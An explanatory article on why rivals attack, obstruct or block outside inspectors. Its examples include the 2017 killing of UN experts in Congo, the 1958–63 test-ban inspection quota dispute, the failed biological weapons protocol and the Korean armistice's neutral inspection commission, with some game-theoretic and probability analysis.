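# Attacks on Outside Inspectors and Blocked Inspection Mandates in Arms Races and AI Competition

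## What outside inspectors do and why rivals attack or block them

Rivals who agree to limit a weapon, a war or a technology seldom trust each other to keep the agreement, so they often ask outsiders to check. The outsiders may be officials of an international organisation, officers from neutral countries, or staff each side sends to the other's sites. They count missiles, take samples, watch a ceasefire line or trace smuggled guns, and report what they find. Governments and armed groups that stood to lose from inspections have shot at inspectors, locked them out, accused them of spying and ended their missions by vote. Proposals to place outside assessors in companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) raise the same problem.

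In March 2017 two UN investigators, Zaida Catalán and Michael Sharp, travelled to the Kasai region of the Democratic Republic of Congo to look into mass killings. They belonged to the group of experts that monitors the UN arms embargo on armed groups in the country. According to Reuters' *Congo colonel sentenced to death over murder of UN experts* (2026), fighters of the Kamuina Nsapu militia stopped them at a bridge near the village of Moyo-Musila, marched them into the bush and shot them. Their bodies lay undiscovered for 16 days. Their Congolese interpreter and motorcycle drivers are still missing.

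Who ordered the killings is in dispute. President Joseph Kabila's government at first blamed the militia, while journalists pointed to senior officials, according to allAfrica's *Au pays, la justice n'a toujours pas été rendue*. Prosecutors later arrested an army colonel, Jean de Dieu Mambweni, and in 2022 a military court sentenced him to ten years for failing to assist people in danger and disobeying orders. Human Rights Watch's *Justice Elusive for UN Experts Murdered in DR Congo* (2026) criticised that trial for not addressing evidence of state complicity, including video of government agents facilitating the experts' journey to the ambush site. On June 5, 2026, an appeal court convicted Mambweni of murder as a war crime and sentenced him to death along with 53 militia members. This was the first time a court had recognised a senior officer's part in planning the murders, according to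 Human Rights Watch's *War Crime Convictions in DR Congo for UN Experts’ Murders* (2026).

Reuters reported that the court heard recordings, attributed to the colonel, in which he allegedly worried that the experts could incriminate the authorities and expose efforts to conceal mass graves. Sharp's father does not believe the colonel acted on his own authority, and the president of Congo's National Human Rights Commission calls the murders a state crime. If the recordings are genuine, someone wanted to hide something from the experts, and the men who shot them may not have known what it was.

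### The terms

In an inspection, outsiders visit a site and get access to people, equipment or records to check a claim about it. Monitoring is continuous or repeated observation, by people or by cameras, sensors and aircraft. Verification is the whole process of judging from evidence whether a party keeps its commitments. Inspectors supply part of that evidence, and governments usually make the judgement themselves.

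The host is the state, armed group or company whose sites the outsiders inspect. The inspectors' mandate is the legal or contractual authority that sets what they may do, where and until when. It might be a treaty, a UN Security Council resolution or a contract. Many mandates provide for managed access, which lets the host cover equipment or redact papers, within agreed limits, to protect secrets unrelated to the agreement. A state can also check a rival without entering its territory by using its own satellites, sensors and signals collection, which diplomats call national technical means.

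A spoiler is a party that gains if an agreement fails and acts to make it fail. Sabotage is deliberate harm to inspectors, their equipment, their data or the process they serve. Spoilers commit sabotage, but so do hosts who would be content for the agreement to survive as long as inspectors don't see a particular site.

### Four motives

Rivals block or attack inspectors for several reasons. Some have broken the agreement and want to hide it, while others want the agreement to fail. A host that keeps its promises may still fear that inspectors' data will help an enemy, and a party protecting an ally may want to shield it from an awkward finding. Much of the difficulty is that these motives look alike from the outside.

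Violators have the simplest reason to obstruct inspectors. They benefit from blocking a visit whenever the penalty for doing so is smaller than the penalty for what the inspectors would have found. A violator therefore has little reason to kill inspectors, and would rather gain time to move what it is hiding and have them leave with an incomplete report.

The usual definition of spoilers comes from the political scientist Stephen Stedman's *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997), which describes them as leaders and parties who believe that a negotiated peace threatens their power, worldview and interests, and who use violence to undermine it. A later version of his typology, in the National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000), separates spoilers who have signed an agreement from those outside it. It also covers the number of spoilers, whether the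 leader or the followers drive the spoiling, and how much the spoiler wants. A limited spoiler has a bounded grievance that a concession could settle. A greedy spoiler expands or shrinks its aims depending on the losses and risks involved, while a total spoiler wants all the power and will not bargain.

For inspectors, the most important distinction is whether a spoiler is inside or outside the agreement. A party that has signed is usually also a host, so it can obstruct inspectors without violence by controlling visas, roads and keys. A party outside the agreement lacks those controls and may have few means other than violence. Distinguishing spoilers by their aims is harder to do in time, since a greedy party under pressure behaves just like a limited one. Stedman's definition also leaves out spoilers who never use violence. *Obstructing the Spoilers of Peace*, from the Israeli security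 institute INSS, observes that in democracies, opponents of an agreement who cannot use force may try to manipulate institutions, legal mechanisms or the media.

*Sabotaging the Peace* (2002), by Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter, uses a game-theoretic model of violence and mistrust to explain how a single killing can wreck an agreement that leaders on both sides want. Suppose a government has made peace with the moderate leaders of a rebel movement, and extremists from the same movement then set off a bomb. The government must decide whether the moderates could not stop the attack or did not try. If it thinks they are weak, it learns little about their intentions, because sincere but weak leaders would have failed too. If it thinks they are strong, it suspects them of complicity and stops honoring the agreement.

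So extremists are most likely to succeed when the targeted side believes the other side's moderates are strong. Kydd and Walter illustrate this result with the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, but one conflict is hardly a test of their model. The reasoning applies to inspectors with little change. If gunmen attack inspectors in a capital full of the host's police, the other side will suspect the host, but the same attack in a province the host plainly does not control is weaker evidence of bad faith.

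Violence can also make the senders of a mission tire of it. Kydd and Walter call this attrition in a later article on the strategies of terrorism, and they quote Osama bin Laden's 1996 boast that the United States had left Beirut and Somalia after losing soldiers there. Those were armed deployments, and fewer casualties would probably be enough to make the senders withdraw a small civilian mission.

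### When an honest host refuses

Hosts that comply with an agreement also turn inspectors away. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that monitoring good enough to detect cheating may reveal too much else about the host. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how the base is laid out and what else is there.

In their model a state A monitors and a state B may arm in secret. B refrains only if

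$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda\,(W - V).$$

On the left, $S$ is the value the deal creates over what the two states would have without it, and so the most A can offer B for compliance. The bracket is the chance that cheating is revealed, either because the secret effort succeeds, with probability $\lambda$, and B displays its new arms, or because it has not yet succeeded and A detects it, with probability $\tau$. On the right, $k$ is the cost of arming, $W$ is what B could get from a conflict once armed, and $V$ is what B gets after A catches it. The factor $\delta$, less than one, discounts the future.

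Better monitoring raises $\tau$, so at some minimum level of monitoring, cheating is no longer worthwhile. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. Their security requirement sets a maximum on how much B can reveal before A would do better to use the information to attack B or arm against it. If satellites and spies already provide the minimum, the two can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise they need inspectors, and a deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

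In an invented example with simpler arithmetic than the model's, a host would gain 30 units from a secret weapon if it got away with it and lose 20 if caught. With a chance of detection $p$, it expects $30(1-p) - 20p = 30 - 50p$, so its expected gain from cheating falls to zero at $p = 0.6$. The rival's satellites alone give a 0.3 chance of detection, so inspectors have to raise it to 0.6.

The rival gets 12 units from keeping the deal and would get 4 from a surprise attack using the intelligence it already has. As inspectors improve detection, the rival also learns about the host's defences. Each ten-point increase in detection makes an attack worth 2 units more if there are few other secrets near the inspected sites, or 4 units more if there are many.

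| Chance of detection | Host's expected gain from cheating | Rival's gain from attack, few secrets nearby | Rival's gain from attack, many secrets nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 4 | 4 |
| 40% | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 50% | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| 60% | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| 70% | −5 | 12 | 20 |
| 80% | −10 | 14 | 24 |

With few secrets nearby, any level of inspection between 60% and 70% leaves the host with nothing to gain by cheating and the rival with nothing to gain by attacking. With many nearby, the host's temptation to cheat is the same, but the rival is tempted to attack at any level above 50%. The host still gains by cheating at 50%, so no level satisfies both sides. When managed access works, it moves the parties from the last column to the one beside it.

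If inspection had no such side effect, Coe and Vaynman prove, some level of monitoring would support a deal however strong the temptation to cheat. In practice, a deal therefore depends on how intrusive inspections must be and what else inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the fissile material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Producing the material requires a few large plants that are hard to disguise. Turning it into bombs is quick, fits inside an ordinary military base and resembles conventional explosives testing, so inspectors would have to visit many bases. Capabilities that closely resemble civilian technology also require more intrusive inspection, so warships should be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar effect.

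Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that limits on armies and air forces would have required, because they might have exposed its military weakness. In 1932 the Admiralty warned the cabinet that inspectors might discover stocks of war material that had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", and the following year the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had guaranteed France against German attack, and ministers feared that France would stop believing in the guarantee if inspectors saw the shortages. The powers never agreed to limit armies or air forces. They did limit large warships without inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build and spies can see it in the shipyard. On Coe and Vaynman's reading, satellites later let the Americans and Soviets count each other's missiles from above, which is why the SALT I talks succeeded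 after a similar proposed freeze had failed in 1964.

The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much arming the trade-off caused. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks matter only because states refuse inspections intrusive enough to satisfy them. This reply seems too hasty, since no inspection would be intrusive enough for some hawks. Jane Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger and partly helpful role. Her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that political uncertainty, such as a leadership transition or social unrest, can make arms control possible, according to the New Books Network's summary.

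Coe and Vaynman accept that, in principle, a neutral inspection body that reports only "complied" or "did not comply" should resolve the dilemma. In practice, both sides must believe that the body will report any violation it finds and that no enemy has planted agents in it. The second belief can be wrong, as when the United States reportedly penetrated the UN inspection commission in Iraq in the 1990s.

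A powerful patron state may have no banned weapons at stake and no inspectors on its soil, but it would still lose a base, a client or an argument if its ally were exposed. It can often protect the ally with a vote, which takes little effort and requires no contact with the inspectors. Unlike a nervous host, a patron gains little from managed access, because it wants to prevent the finding itself.

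### Five methods

The crudest method is violence against inspectors or damage to their cameras, vehicles and sensors. It is conspicuous, which suits a spoiler but usually not a violator, unless the violator can get someone else to do it. According to *Army colonel among 54 sentenced to death for murder of UN experts* (Tasamba, 2026), the Congolese appeal court found that Mambweni had "trapped" the two experts, and militiamen carried out the killing.

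Denying or delaying inspectors' access is less conspicuous than attacking them. The host may withhold a visa, close a road and cite the inspectors' safety, or say it can't find the person who has the key. Each refusal may have an innocent explanation, so the inspectors must decide how many to tolerate before they complain to whoever sent them. Complaining early makes them look partisan, but evidence may disappear while they wait.

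A host or its friends can also discredit the inspecting body or infiltrate it. An accusation of espionage is easy to make and takes years to disprove, and a single spy on a team makes every earlier accusation more believable, including the false ones. An intelligence service that uses inspectors as cover therefore damages the agreement its own government signed.

An opponent may instead end the mandate. UN peacekeepers deploy with the consent of the host government, which can withdraw it at any time and force them to leave. Villa (2021), in *Externalities of Consent*, argues that this threat alone gives governments power over a mission that rebels in the same war lack. Any inspectorate that works by consent faces the same threat. Its staff know that a harsh report may end their mandate, and they may soften it without being asked.

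The last method is to keep a mandate from being granted. Negotiators argue about the number of visits or the composition of the teams until the talks lapse, or a patron blocks the vote. This may be the most effective of the five methods, and it is the hardest to count because nobody is hurt, no inspector goes home, and there is no incident to report.

### What the statistics cover

Systematic evidence on violence against outsiders in conflict zones comes mainly from research on peacekeepers. The main source is the Peacemakers at Risk dataset of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research group. Lindberg Bromley (2018), in *Introducing the UCDP Peacemakers at Risk dataset, sub-Saharan Africa, 1989–2009*, compiled reported incidents in which violence killed or injured peacekeepers in that region and period. In an online appendix, she discusses gaps in the reporting as a possible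 source of bias. Incidents in remote places are presumably the most likely to be missing. The data also end before the UN mission in Mali began in 2013.

Fjelde, Hultman and Lindberg Bromley (2016) argue in *Offsetting Losses* that peacekeepers change the terms on which a government and a rebel group fight and negotiate, and that a losing group can recover some leverage by attacking the peacekeepers. In line with this, they found that attacks in African wars became more likely after rebels had suffered battlefield losses. Di Salvatore and colleagues build on this idea. They expect a UN mission to deter violence in general, but argue that it can also push some rebels towards terrorism, depending on how strong the group was relative to the government before the peacekeepers arrived.

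Obstruction is harder to measure than violence because the news seldom covers a patrol being turned back. The Uppsala data record violence, so they omit roadblocks where nobody fires. Armed groups that attack civilians presumably share the violator's motive, since they have reason to keep peacekeeping patrols away from the places where they do it.

Small local aid projects may also help prevent attacks on peacekeepers. *Buying Hearts and Minds, Securing Blue Helmets*, a recent article in *International Studies Quarterly*, uses geo-located data from the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Mali and South Sudan. It finds that armed groups attacked peacekeepers less in districts where missions had paid for more of these projects. The proposed explanation is that grateful civilians pass on warnings. But missions may also prefer to fund projects in districts that are already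 calming down, so the effect may be smaller than it appears.

The bargaining result applies poorly to inspectors. Peacekeepers are armed and numerous, and they can deny ground to a rebel group, but a team of six collecting samples doesn't change anyone's position on the battlefield. A losing faction gains little by shooting them unless their report would affect the war. The reasoning about roadblocks applies much better, though no figures here support it. People who attack civilians want no witnesses, and an inspector's whole job is to witness. The finding about local aid is probably useful to ceasefire monitors who live among villagers, but it is of little use to a team inside a closed weapons plant.

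The peacekeeping data also lean towards attacks by rebels, the group Fjelde and her colleagues study. The hosts of arms inspectors, however, are mostly governments, which can keep inspectors out by cancelling their visas. Every dataset of attacks on deployed missions leaves out the missions that an opponent kept from deploying, so a region may have no recorded attacks because inspectors were never let in. The Uppsala data exclude Catalán and Sharp because they died eight years after the series ends and were not peacekeepers.

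## Inspections never authorised for nuclear tests and biological weapons

From 1958 to 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. They never agreed on how often foreigners could visit the site of a suspicious tremor, and they never sent an inspector. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to inspect for biological weapons after more than six years of talks.

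The nuclear talks grew out of alarm about fallout. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew, and many doctors and biologists warned that tests were spreading radioactive material around the world. Monitors could detect explosions in the air or the ocean from sound waves, radio signals or debris, but from a distance they could detect a bomb set off deep underground only by its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

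### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains that in 1958 seismologists had one accepted way to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. But a weak signal emerges gradually from background noise, so often nobody can tell which way the ground moved first.

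The experts from East and West who met in Geneva that July had data from only one fully contained underground test, an American shot called Rainier. It had a yield of 1.7 kilotons, equal to the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts worldwide. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 posts to identify 90% of events the size of a one-kiloton explosion. The experts settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts, which they expected to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. They could not fill the gaps with existing Soviet stations, because a technician could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires.

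According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a CIA account of the meeting, even this network would leave 20 to 100 events of five kilotons or more unidentified each year. On-site inspections were therefore proposed. A team would search the area for new tunnels, mine shafts and instruments, and if suspicion was very high it might drill hundreds of feet for radioactive material. Scoville admitted that proof would be hard to obtain, but he thought that visits to the unexplained events and a random sample of smaller ones would make a violator feel insecure. The Soviet experts accepted inspection in principle, but Moscow wanted a veto over each visit.

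The technical outlook then got worse. After new American tests in October 1958, the US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China, would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that a bomb in a large enough underground cavity might produce a signal 300 times weaker. The physicist Hans Bethe, who helped present this theory in Geneva, recalled that the Russians seemed stunned that anyone thought them capable of cheating on that scale.

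A 1961 American test in New Mexico would have passed for an earthquake under an inspection rule the Soviets had proposed. The rule would have limited inspectors to 200 square kilometres around an event's estimated location and barred any search if the estimated depth was more than 60 kilometres. The New Mexico test site lay outside the search area based on seismologists' estimate of its location. They also estimated the explosion's depth at about 130 kilometres, when it was roughly 350 metres.

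Romney's estimate was far too high. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s, the number of Soviet and Chinese earthquakes that could be mistaken for five-kiloton explosions was approximately zero a year. Seismologists had found that when an explosion and an earthquake send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the explosion produces much weaker surface waves. By the late 1960s they could monitor underground tests about as well as Washington had wanted in 1963, without the Geneva network. The early pessimism may have been honest, given how little data anyone had, but it made inspections seem more necessary than they were.

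### From twenty against three to seven against three

In February 1960 the United States proposed to inspect about 30% of unidentified events, which it expected to mean 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union. Moscow countered with three that August, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew that offer, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

The American figure rested on a ratio of one inspection for every five unidentified events. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, the US negotiator, Dean (1963), recalled explaining this to the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov. Soviet scientists had counted no more than 60 such events a year on their territory, which implied 12 inspections. American scientists thought there might be 100, which implied 20. Dean said in autumn 1962 that the number could fall to around eight to ten as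 instruments improved.

Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December 1962 that he would accept two or three inspections, apparently believing that Dean had offered to settle for two to four. Kennedy replied in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Dean said he had answered "emphatically no" to two or three. Soviet negotiators kept citing the lower offer anyway, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

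In February 1963, the United States lowered its demand to seven inspections. Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, reported a "complete impasse" between this American minimum and a Soviet maximum of three in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*. The administration had considered accepting five or six, but Wiesner saw no evidence that Moscow would agree to that either. The two sides were also deadlocked at seven and three over the number of automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil.

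The Soviet Union objected that inspections could be used for espionage, and Khrushchev often said that three a year were enough and any more would amount to spying. American negotiators offered safeguards of the kind now called managed access. Soviet observers would watch the inspectors work, both sides would agree on special arrangements for sensitive areas, and the host could control the journey to the site. But the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records that the Americans also wanted each team to search 700 to 800 square kilometres. Having fewer seismic stations made it harder to locate an event precisely, so Soviet secrecy about stations enlarged the area that foreigners would need to search.

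Seven searches of that size would have covered about 0.02% of Soviet territory, and American satellites had been photographing the country since 1960. The espionage risk therefore looks small in hindsight, though a single search near a missile base could have been damaging. Scoville thought the Soviets wanted to avoid large numbers of foreign observers, flights over their territory and free access to sites, which fits the trade-off between monitoring and secrecy described earlier. He did not think they were planning to cheat, and predicted that they would openly abandon a moratorium rather than risk being caught testing in secret. They did so in August 1961, announcing that they would resume testing and then starting a large series they had evidently been preparing for some time.

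Wiesner looked for a way around the impasse by considering where Soviet earthquakes occurred. About three quarters of them were in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, both remote areas. He suggested accepting Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and adding two that could be used only in the Kuriles. He judged that this would deter cheating about as well as a quota of five. The proposal was sensible because there were few military secrets for the extra inspectors to see there.

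### How much four more inspections would have added

Suppose seismographs record $N$ suspicious events in a year, $k$ of them are secret tests, and inspectors visit $n$ events chosen at random. There are $\binom{N}{n}$ ways to choose the visits, and $\binom{N-k}{n}$ of those miss every test. The chance of visiting at least one test is therefore

$$1-\frac{\binom{N-k}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

If one of N events is a secret test, n inspections have an $n/N$ chance of picking it. With 70 events, which is within the range of 60 to 100 that Dean cited, three inspections have a 4% chance of picking the test and seven have a 10% chance. A count of 15 is at the top of an American estimate from August 1962, which covered only Soviet events of magnitude 4.75 or more.

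| Suspicious events | Secret tests among them | Chance with 3 inspections | Chance with 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 | 4% | 10% |
| 70 | 2 | 8% | 19% |
| 70 | 5 | 20% | 42% |
| 70 | 10 | 37% | 68% |
| 15 | 1 | 20% | 47% |
| 15 | 2 | 37% | 73% |

If a country hides one test among 70 suspicious events, the choice between three and seven inspections hardly matters. Three would have a 4% chance of reaching the test and seven a 10% chance, and a government willing to run the first risk would probably run the second. The difference matters more for a weapons programme that needs several tests. With five tests, seven inspections would have about a 40% chance of reaching at least one, compared with about 20% for three. The number of suspicious events matters even more than the number of inspections. Three inspections among 15 events are twice as likely to reach a single test as seven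 among 70, so better seismographs, by ruling out more earthquakes, could have helped more than the four extra inspections in dispute.

A quota of three inspections a year would also have left only two for most of the year, compared with six under the American proposal. William Foster, who led the American side in the January 1963 talks, pointed out that one inspection would have to be saved until late in the year, because a violator could test freely once the quota ran out.

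On the other hand, the formula assumes that inspectors choose events at random. In practice they would have picked events in places that rarely have earthquakes, or near sites that intelligence had flagged, so their chances would have been better than the table suggests.

The formula also leaves out much of what could go wrong. In *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18*, Smith told General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had listed four probabilities to consider: that the seismographs detect the event, that the inspectors select it, that the area they search contains the test site, and that they find evidence there. The formula covers only the second. Smith calculated that five inspections a year would have about one chance in 100 of discovering a violation, and six only three in 100, even on fairly liberal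 assumptions.

Some of the ban's supporters argued that secret underground tests could not change the military balance. Smith replied that inspections would then be unnecessary, and that if such tests could change the balance, a system with a 3% chance of success was no protection. He thought Washington's main aim was to establish the "principle of inspection", and warned that a poor system would set a bad precedent.

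### The Senate and the treaty of 1963

Kennedy had a political reason to hold out for more than three inspections. He needed two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and he wanted a larger margin. In January 1963 the physicist Edward Teller told Republican congressmen that accepting the Soviet proposals would amount to an unpoliced moratorium. At congressional hearings in March, Romney testified that exploding a bomb in a cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of 200. Richards and Zavales conclude that a comprehensive ban would probably have lacked the votes even if Moscow had accepted a compromise number.

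On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British envoys in Moscow that he would allow no inspections and withdrew his earlier offer of two or three, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The envoys turned to a partial ban that their governments had drafted the year before. Ten days later the three powers initialled a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty allowed underground tests, and it provided for no inspections because each side expected to detect violations by national technical means. In the Congressional Record's *Mr. Fulbright. The On-Site Inspections* (1963), Senator J. William Fulbright reassured a colleague that the on-site inspections debated in Geneva had concerned only underground tests.

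The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 that September. The Joint Chiefs had insisted on an extensive underground testing programme in return for their support. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development.

### The biological weapons protocol

Governments agreed in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention not to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons, but they created no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where five states hold a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly ran a huge germ weapons programme, as Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

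In 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add inspections, and in March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, circulated a complete draft. Under it, governments would declare biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new international body would visit randomly chosen declared sites and could also investigate suspected violations at other sites.

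On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft, even with further changes. He said it would not catch or deter cheats but would put biodefence secrets and confidential business information at risk. Critics found it odd to call the inspections both too weak and too intrusive.

The two complaints can both be true. A secret nuclear test would at least appear among the year's suspicious tremors, but a secret germ-weapons laboratory would not appear on a list of declared sites. In the formula, $k$ would be zero, so random visits to declared sites would never find the laboratory, however many the inspectors made, and honest laboratories would receive all the visits.

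Supporters of the draft replied that random visits had the more modest purpose of making it riskier to hide a weapons programme in a declared vaccine plant, which is convenient cover because it already has the staff and equipment. They argued that a violator who used a hidden site instead would have to leave it out of the declarations, so its discovery would be strong evidence of bad faith. They also pointed out that American negotiators had themselves pressed for some of the limits that weakened the text. The first reply seems only partly persuasive to me, because it depends on intelligence agencies finding the hidden site.

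The American drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, opposed random visits. A biotechnology company's most valuable secret may be the strain of microbe it uses, and a visitor could carry off enough on a swab to copy it. Companies also feared that a visit from weapons inspectors would damage their reputation even if the inspectors found nothing. Defenders of the protocol answered that the draft let the host decide how much access to give during random visits. Britain had run practice inspections at its own sites in the 1990s and concluded that managed access could protect commercial secrets.

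Biodefence was probably harder to reconcile with inspection. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American projects that included a small germ-production plant built from commercial equipment and a plan to make a potentially vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax. Officials described the work as defensive, while some arms control experts thought it came close to violating the convention. Inspectors would have struggled to tell who was right, because defensive research may also require making small amounts of a dangerous agent. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the members never completed the protocol.

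### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

The chemical industry had taken the opposite course a decade earlier. During the negotiations for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, the industry's trade associations advised governments on inspection procedures, and companies hosted trial inspections at their plants. They helped shape rules on confidentiality and on which plants inspectors would visit. The American association then lobbied for Senate approval of the treaty, which came in 1997. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites the resulting "rigorous inspections" as a precedent for regulating AI.

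Chemical companies had commercial reasons to cooperate. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay outside it, so American firms stood to lose exports if the Senate refused to ratify it. They also wanted to distance themselves from the poison gas that Iraq had used in the 1980s. Drug companies faced no comparable loss if the biological protocol failed.

Inspectors can also detect a chemical weapons programme more easily than a biological one. A militarily useful stock of nerve agent usually weighs tonnes, and inspectors can compare a plant's records of what came in with what went out. A few microbes can grow into a large stock within days, so inspectors learn little from a missing gram. Many dangerous microbes also occur in nature, so a positive sample may have an innocent explanation. Better cooperation from the drug industry would not have removed these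 difficulties.

The chemical inspectors' strongest power is the short-notice "challenge inspection", which any member can demand of a suspected site in another member state. It goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. But a 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

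## Neutral arms inspectors in Korea from 1953 to 1958

The armistice that halted the Korean War in July 1953 put arms inspectors on both sides of the front, five years before the test-ban talks opened. They began work that August. In June 1956 the American-led United Nations Command ordered them out of the South, and the teams in the North left within days. By early 1958 the United States had nuclear weapons in Korea, although the armistice barred both sides from adding to their weapons there.

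### One weapon in for one weapon out

Paragraph 13(d) of the armistice barred both sides from bringing additional combat aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons or ammunition into Korea. Each could replace what it had lost, worn out or used up, but only "piece-for-piece of the same effectiveness and the same type". Paragraph 13(c) set a similar rule for soldiers. Both sides had to report every shipment.

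The rule did not stop either side from making weapons inside Korea, and the two sides quarrelled over whether it covered spare parts. It also made no allowance for technical progress, so an army with worn-out propeller fighters could import only more propeller fighters to replace them.

A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to check the reports. The UN Command chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Koreans and Chinese chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The armistice counted a country as neutral if its combat troops had stayed out of the war, so Poland and Czechoslovakia qualified although they were Soviet allies, and Sweden qualified although it had sent the South a field hospital. The commission had 20 teams, each with officers from both pairs of countries. Ten were stationed at designated ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South. The other ten were mobile teams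 based at Panmunjom, on the front line, ready to investigate alleged violations elsewhere.

The UN side had wanted inspectors to be able to go anywhere at any time. The North Koreans and Chinese refused, according to Jonsson's *Peace-keeping in the Korean Peninsula* (2009), the fullest history of the commission's work. The Swiss inspector Gottfried Weilenmann later wrote that more than 99% of the land border and coast lay outside the teams' control. The list of northern sites omitted the main port, Nampo, and Pyongyang's airport. Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation in 1953, thought effective control would take at least a hundred sites on each side.

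### Empty stations in the North

Northern officials obstructed the teams from the first week, and Swedish inspectors came to call themselves "supervised supervisors". At Chongjin on 20 August 1953, officials would not let inspectors find out whether the airport had a usable runway. At Sinuiju, on the Chinese border, the team had to announce each visit to the railway station in advance, and usually found the station empty. Grafström went there in November and saw many boxes of apples. At Manpo, trains from China passed through a tunnel before they reached the inspectors, so crews could unload cargo before inspection.

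The North's reports were hard to believe. For the first year of the armistice, the UN Command reported 287,343 military arrivals and 362,122 departures, while the North reported 12,748 arrivals and 31,201 departures. Up to May 1955, the UN Command reported 16,141 movements of combat aircraft and the North reported none, though an air force could hardly have kept jets flying for nearly two years without importing replacements.

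Inspectors at first saw much more in the South. One Swede recalled having "access to everything", although Grafström complained that the UN Command was careless about handing in its reports. On 14 April 1954, the Command imposed restrictions like those in the North. Inspectors could no longer see original documents, and they had to apply before each inspection.

American commanders complained, with some justification, that the Polish and Czechoslovak officers were spying. Major General Paul Mohn, who headed the Swedish delegation after Grafström, watched Poles photograph warships in Pusan harbour, and the Swiss member reported that Poles and Czechoslovaks were asking for papers on all cargo, including goods with no military use. The UN Command was therefore giving away a good deal of information in return for inspections from which it learned almost nothing about the North.

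### Two votes against two

The commission had no chairman with a casting vote, so either pair of members could block a decision. In October 1953 the UN Command asked for a mobile team to visit Uiju airfield, near the Chinese border, where it suspected the North had brought in crated jet fighters. The Poles and Czechoslovaks first objected to sending anyone. When the team arrived, the Swedes and Swiss saw camouflaged jets. The team needed to know whether those aircraft had been there before the armistice. The airfield's flight records might have shown this, but the base commander said they were secret. The Poles and Czechoslovaks argued that the complaint had concerned only crates, and the commission sent no report.

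Jonsson describes several other disputes that ended the same way.

| Date | Dispute | Sweden and Switzerland | Poland and Czechoslovakia | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1953 | Alleged obstruction of the northern side's Red Cross teams in southern prison camps | Complaint unfounded | Complaint justified | Two separate reports |
| September 1953 | Unreported grenade throwers in Pusan harbour | No violation | Violation | No joint report |
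| October 1953 | Jets at Uiju | North not cleared without flight records | No violation | No report |
| November 1953 to February 1954 | Six UN Command requests for mobile teams in the North | For | Against | Requests refused |
| November 1956 | Northern request to check whether a downed southern plane was armed | Against | For | No team sent |

In every case each pair sided with the party that had nominated it, but that does not make the pairs equally partisan. A Swede found the grenade throwers in 318 crates on the UN Command's own docks, and an investigation showed that they had arrived before the armistice. At Uiju the Swedes and Swiss asked for evidence that could have cleared the North. Jonsson is more cautious and considers it virtually impossible to prove whether they were objective.

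A finding that blamed either side almost always failed by two votes to two, but the four members could agree on other matters. From September 1954 they submitted joint monthly reports, in which they increasingly did no more than check each side's figures for consistency. All four also rejected South Korea's August 1955 order for the teams to leave, according to Papers Past's *SOUTH KOREAN ULTIMATUM*, a newspaper report from that week.

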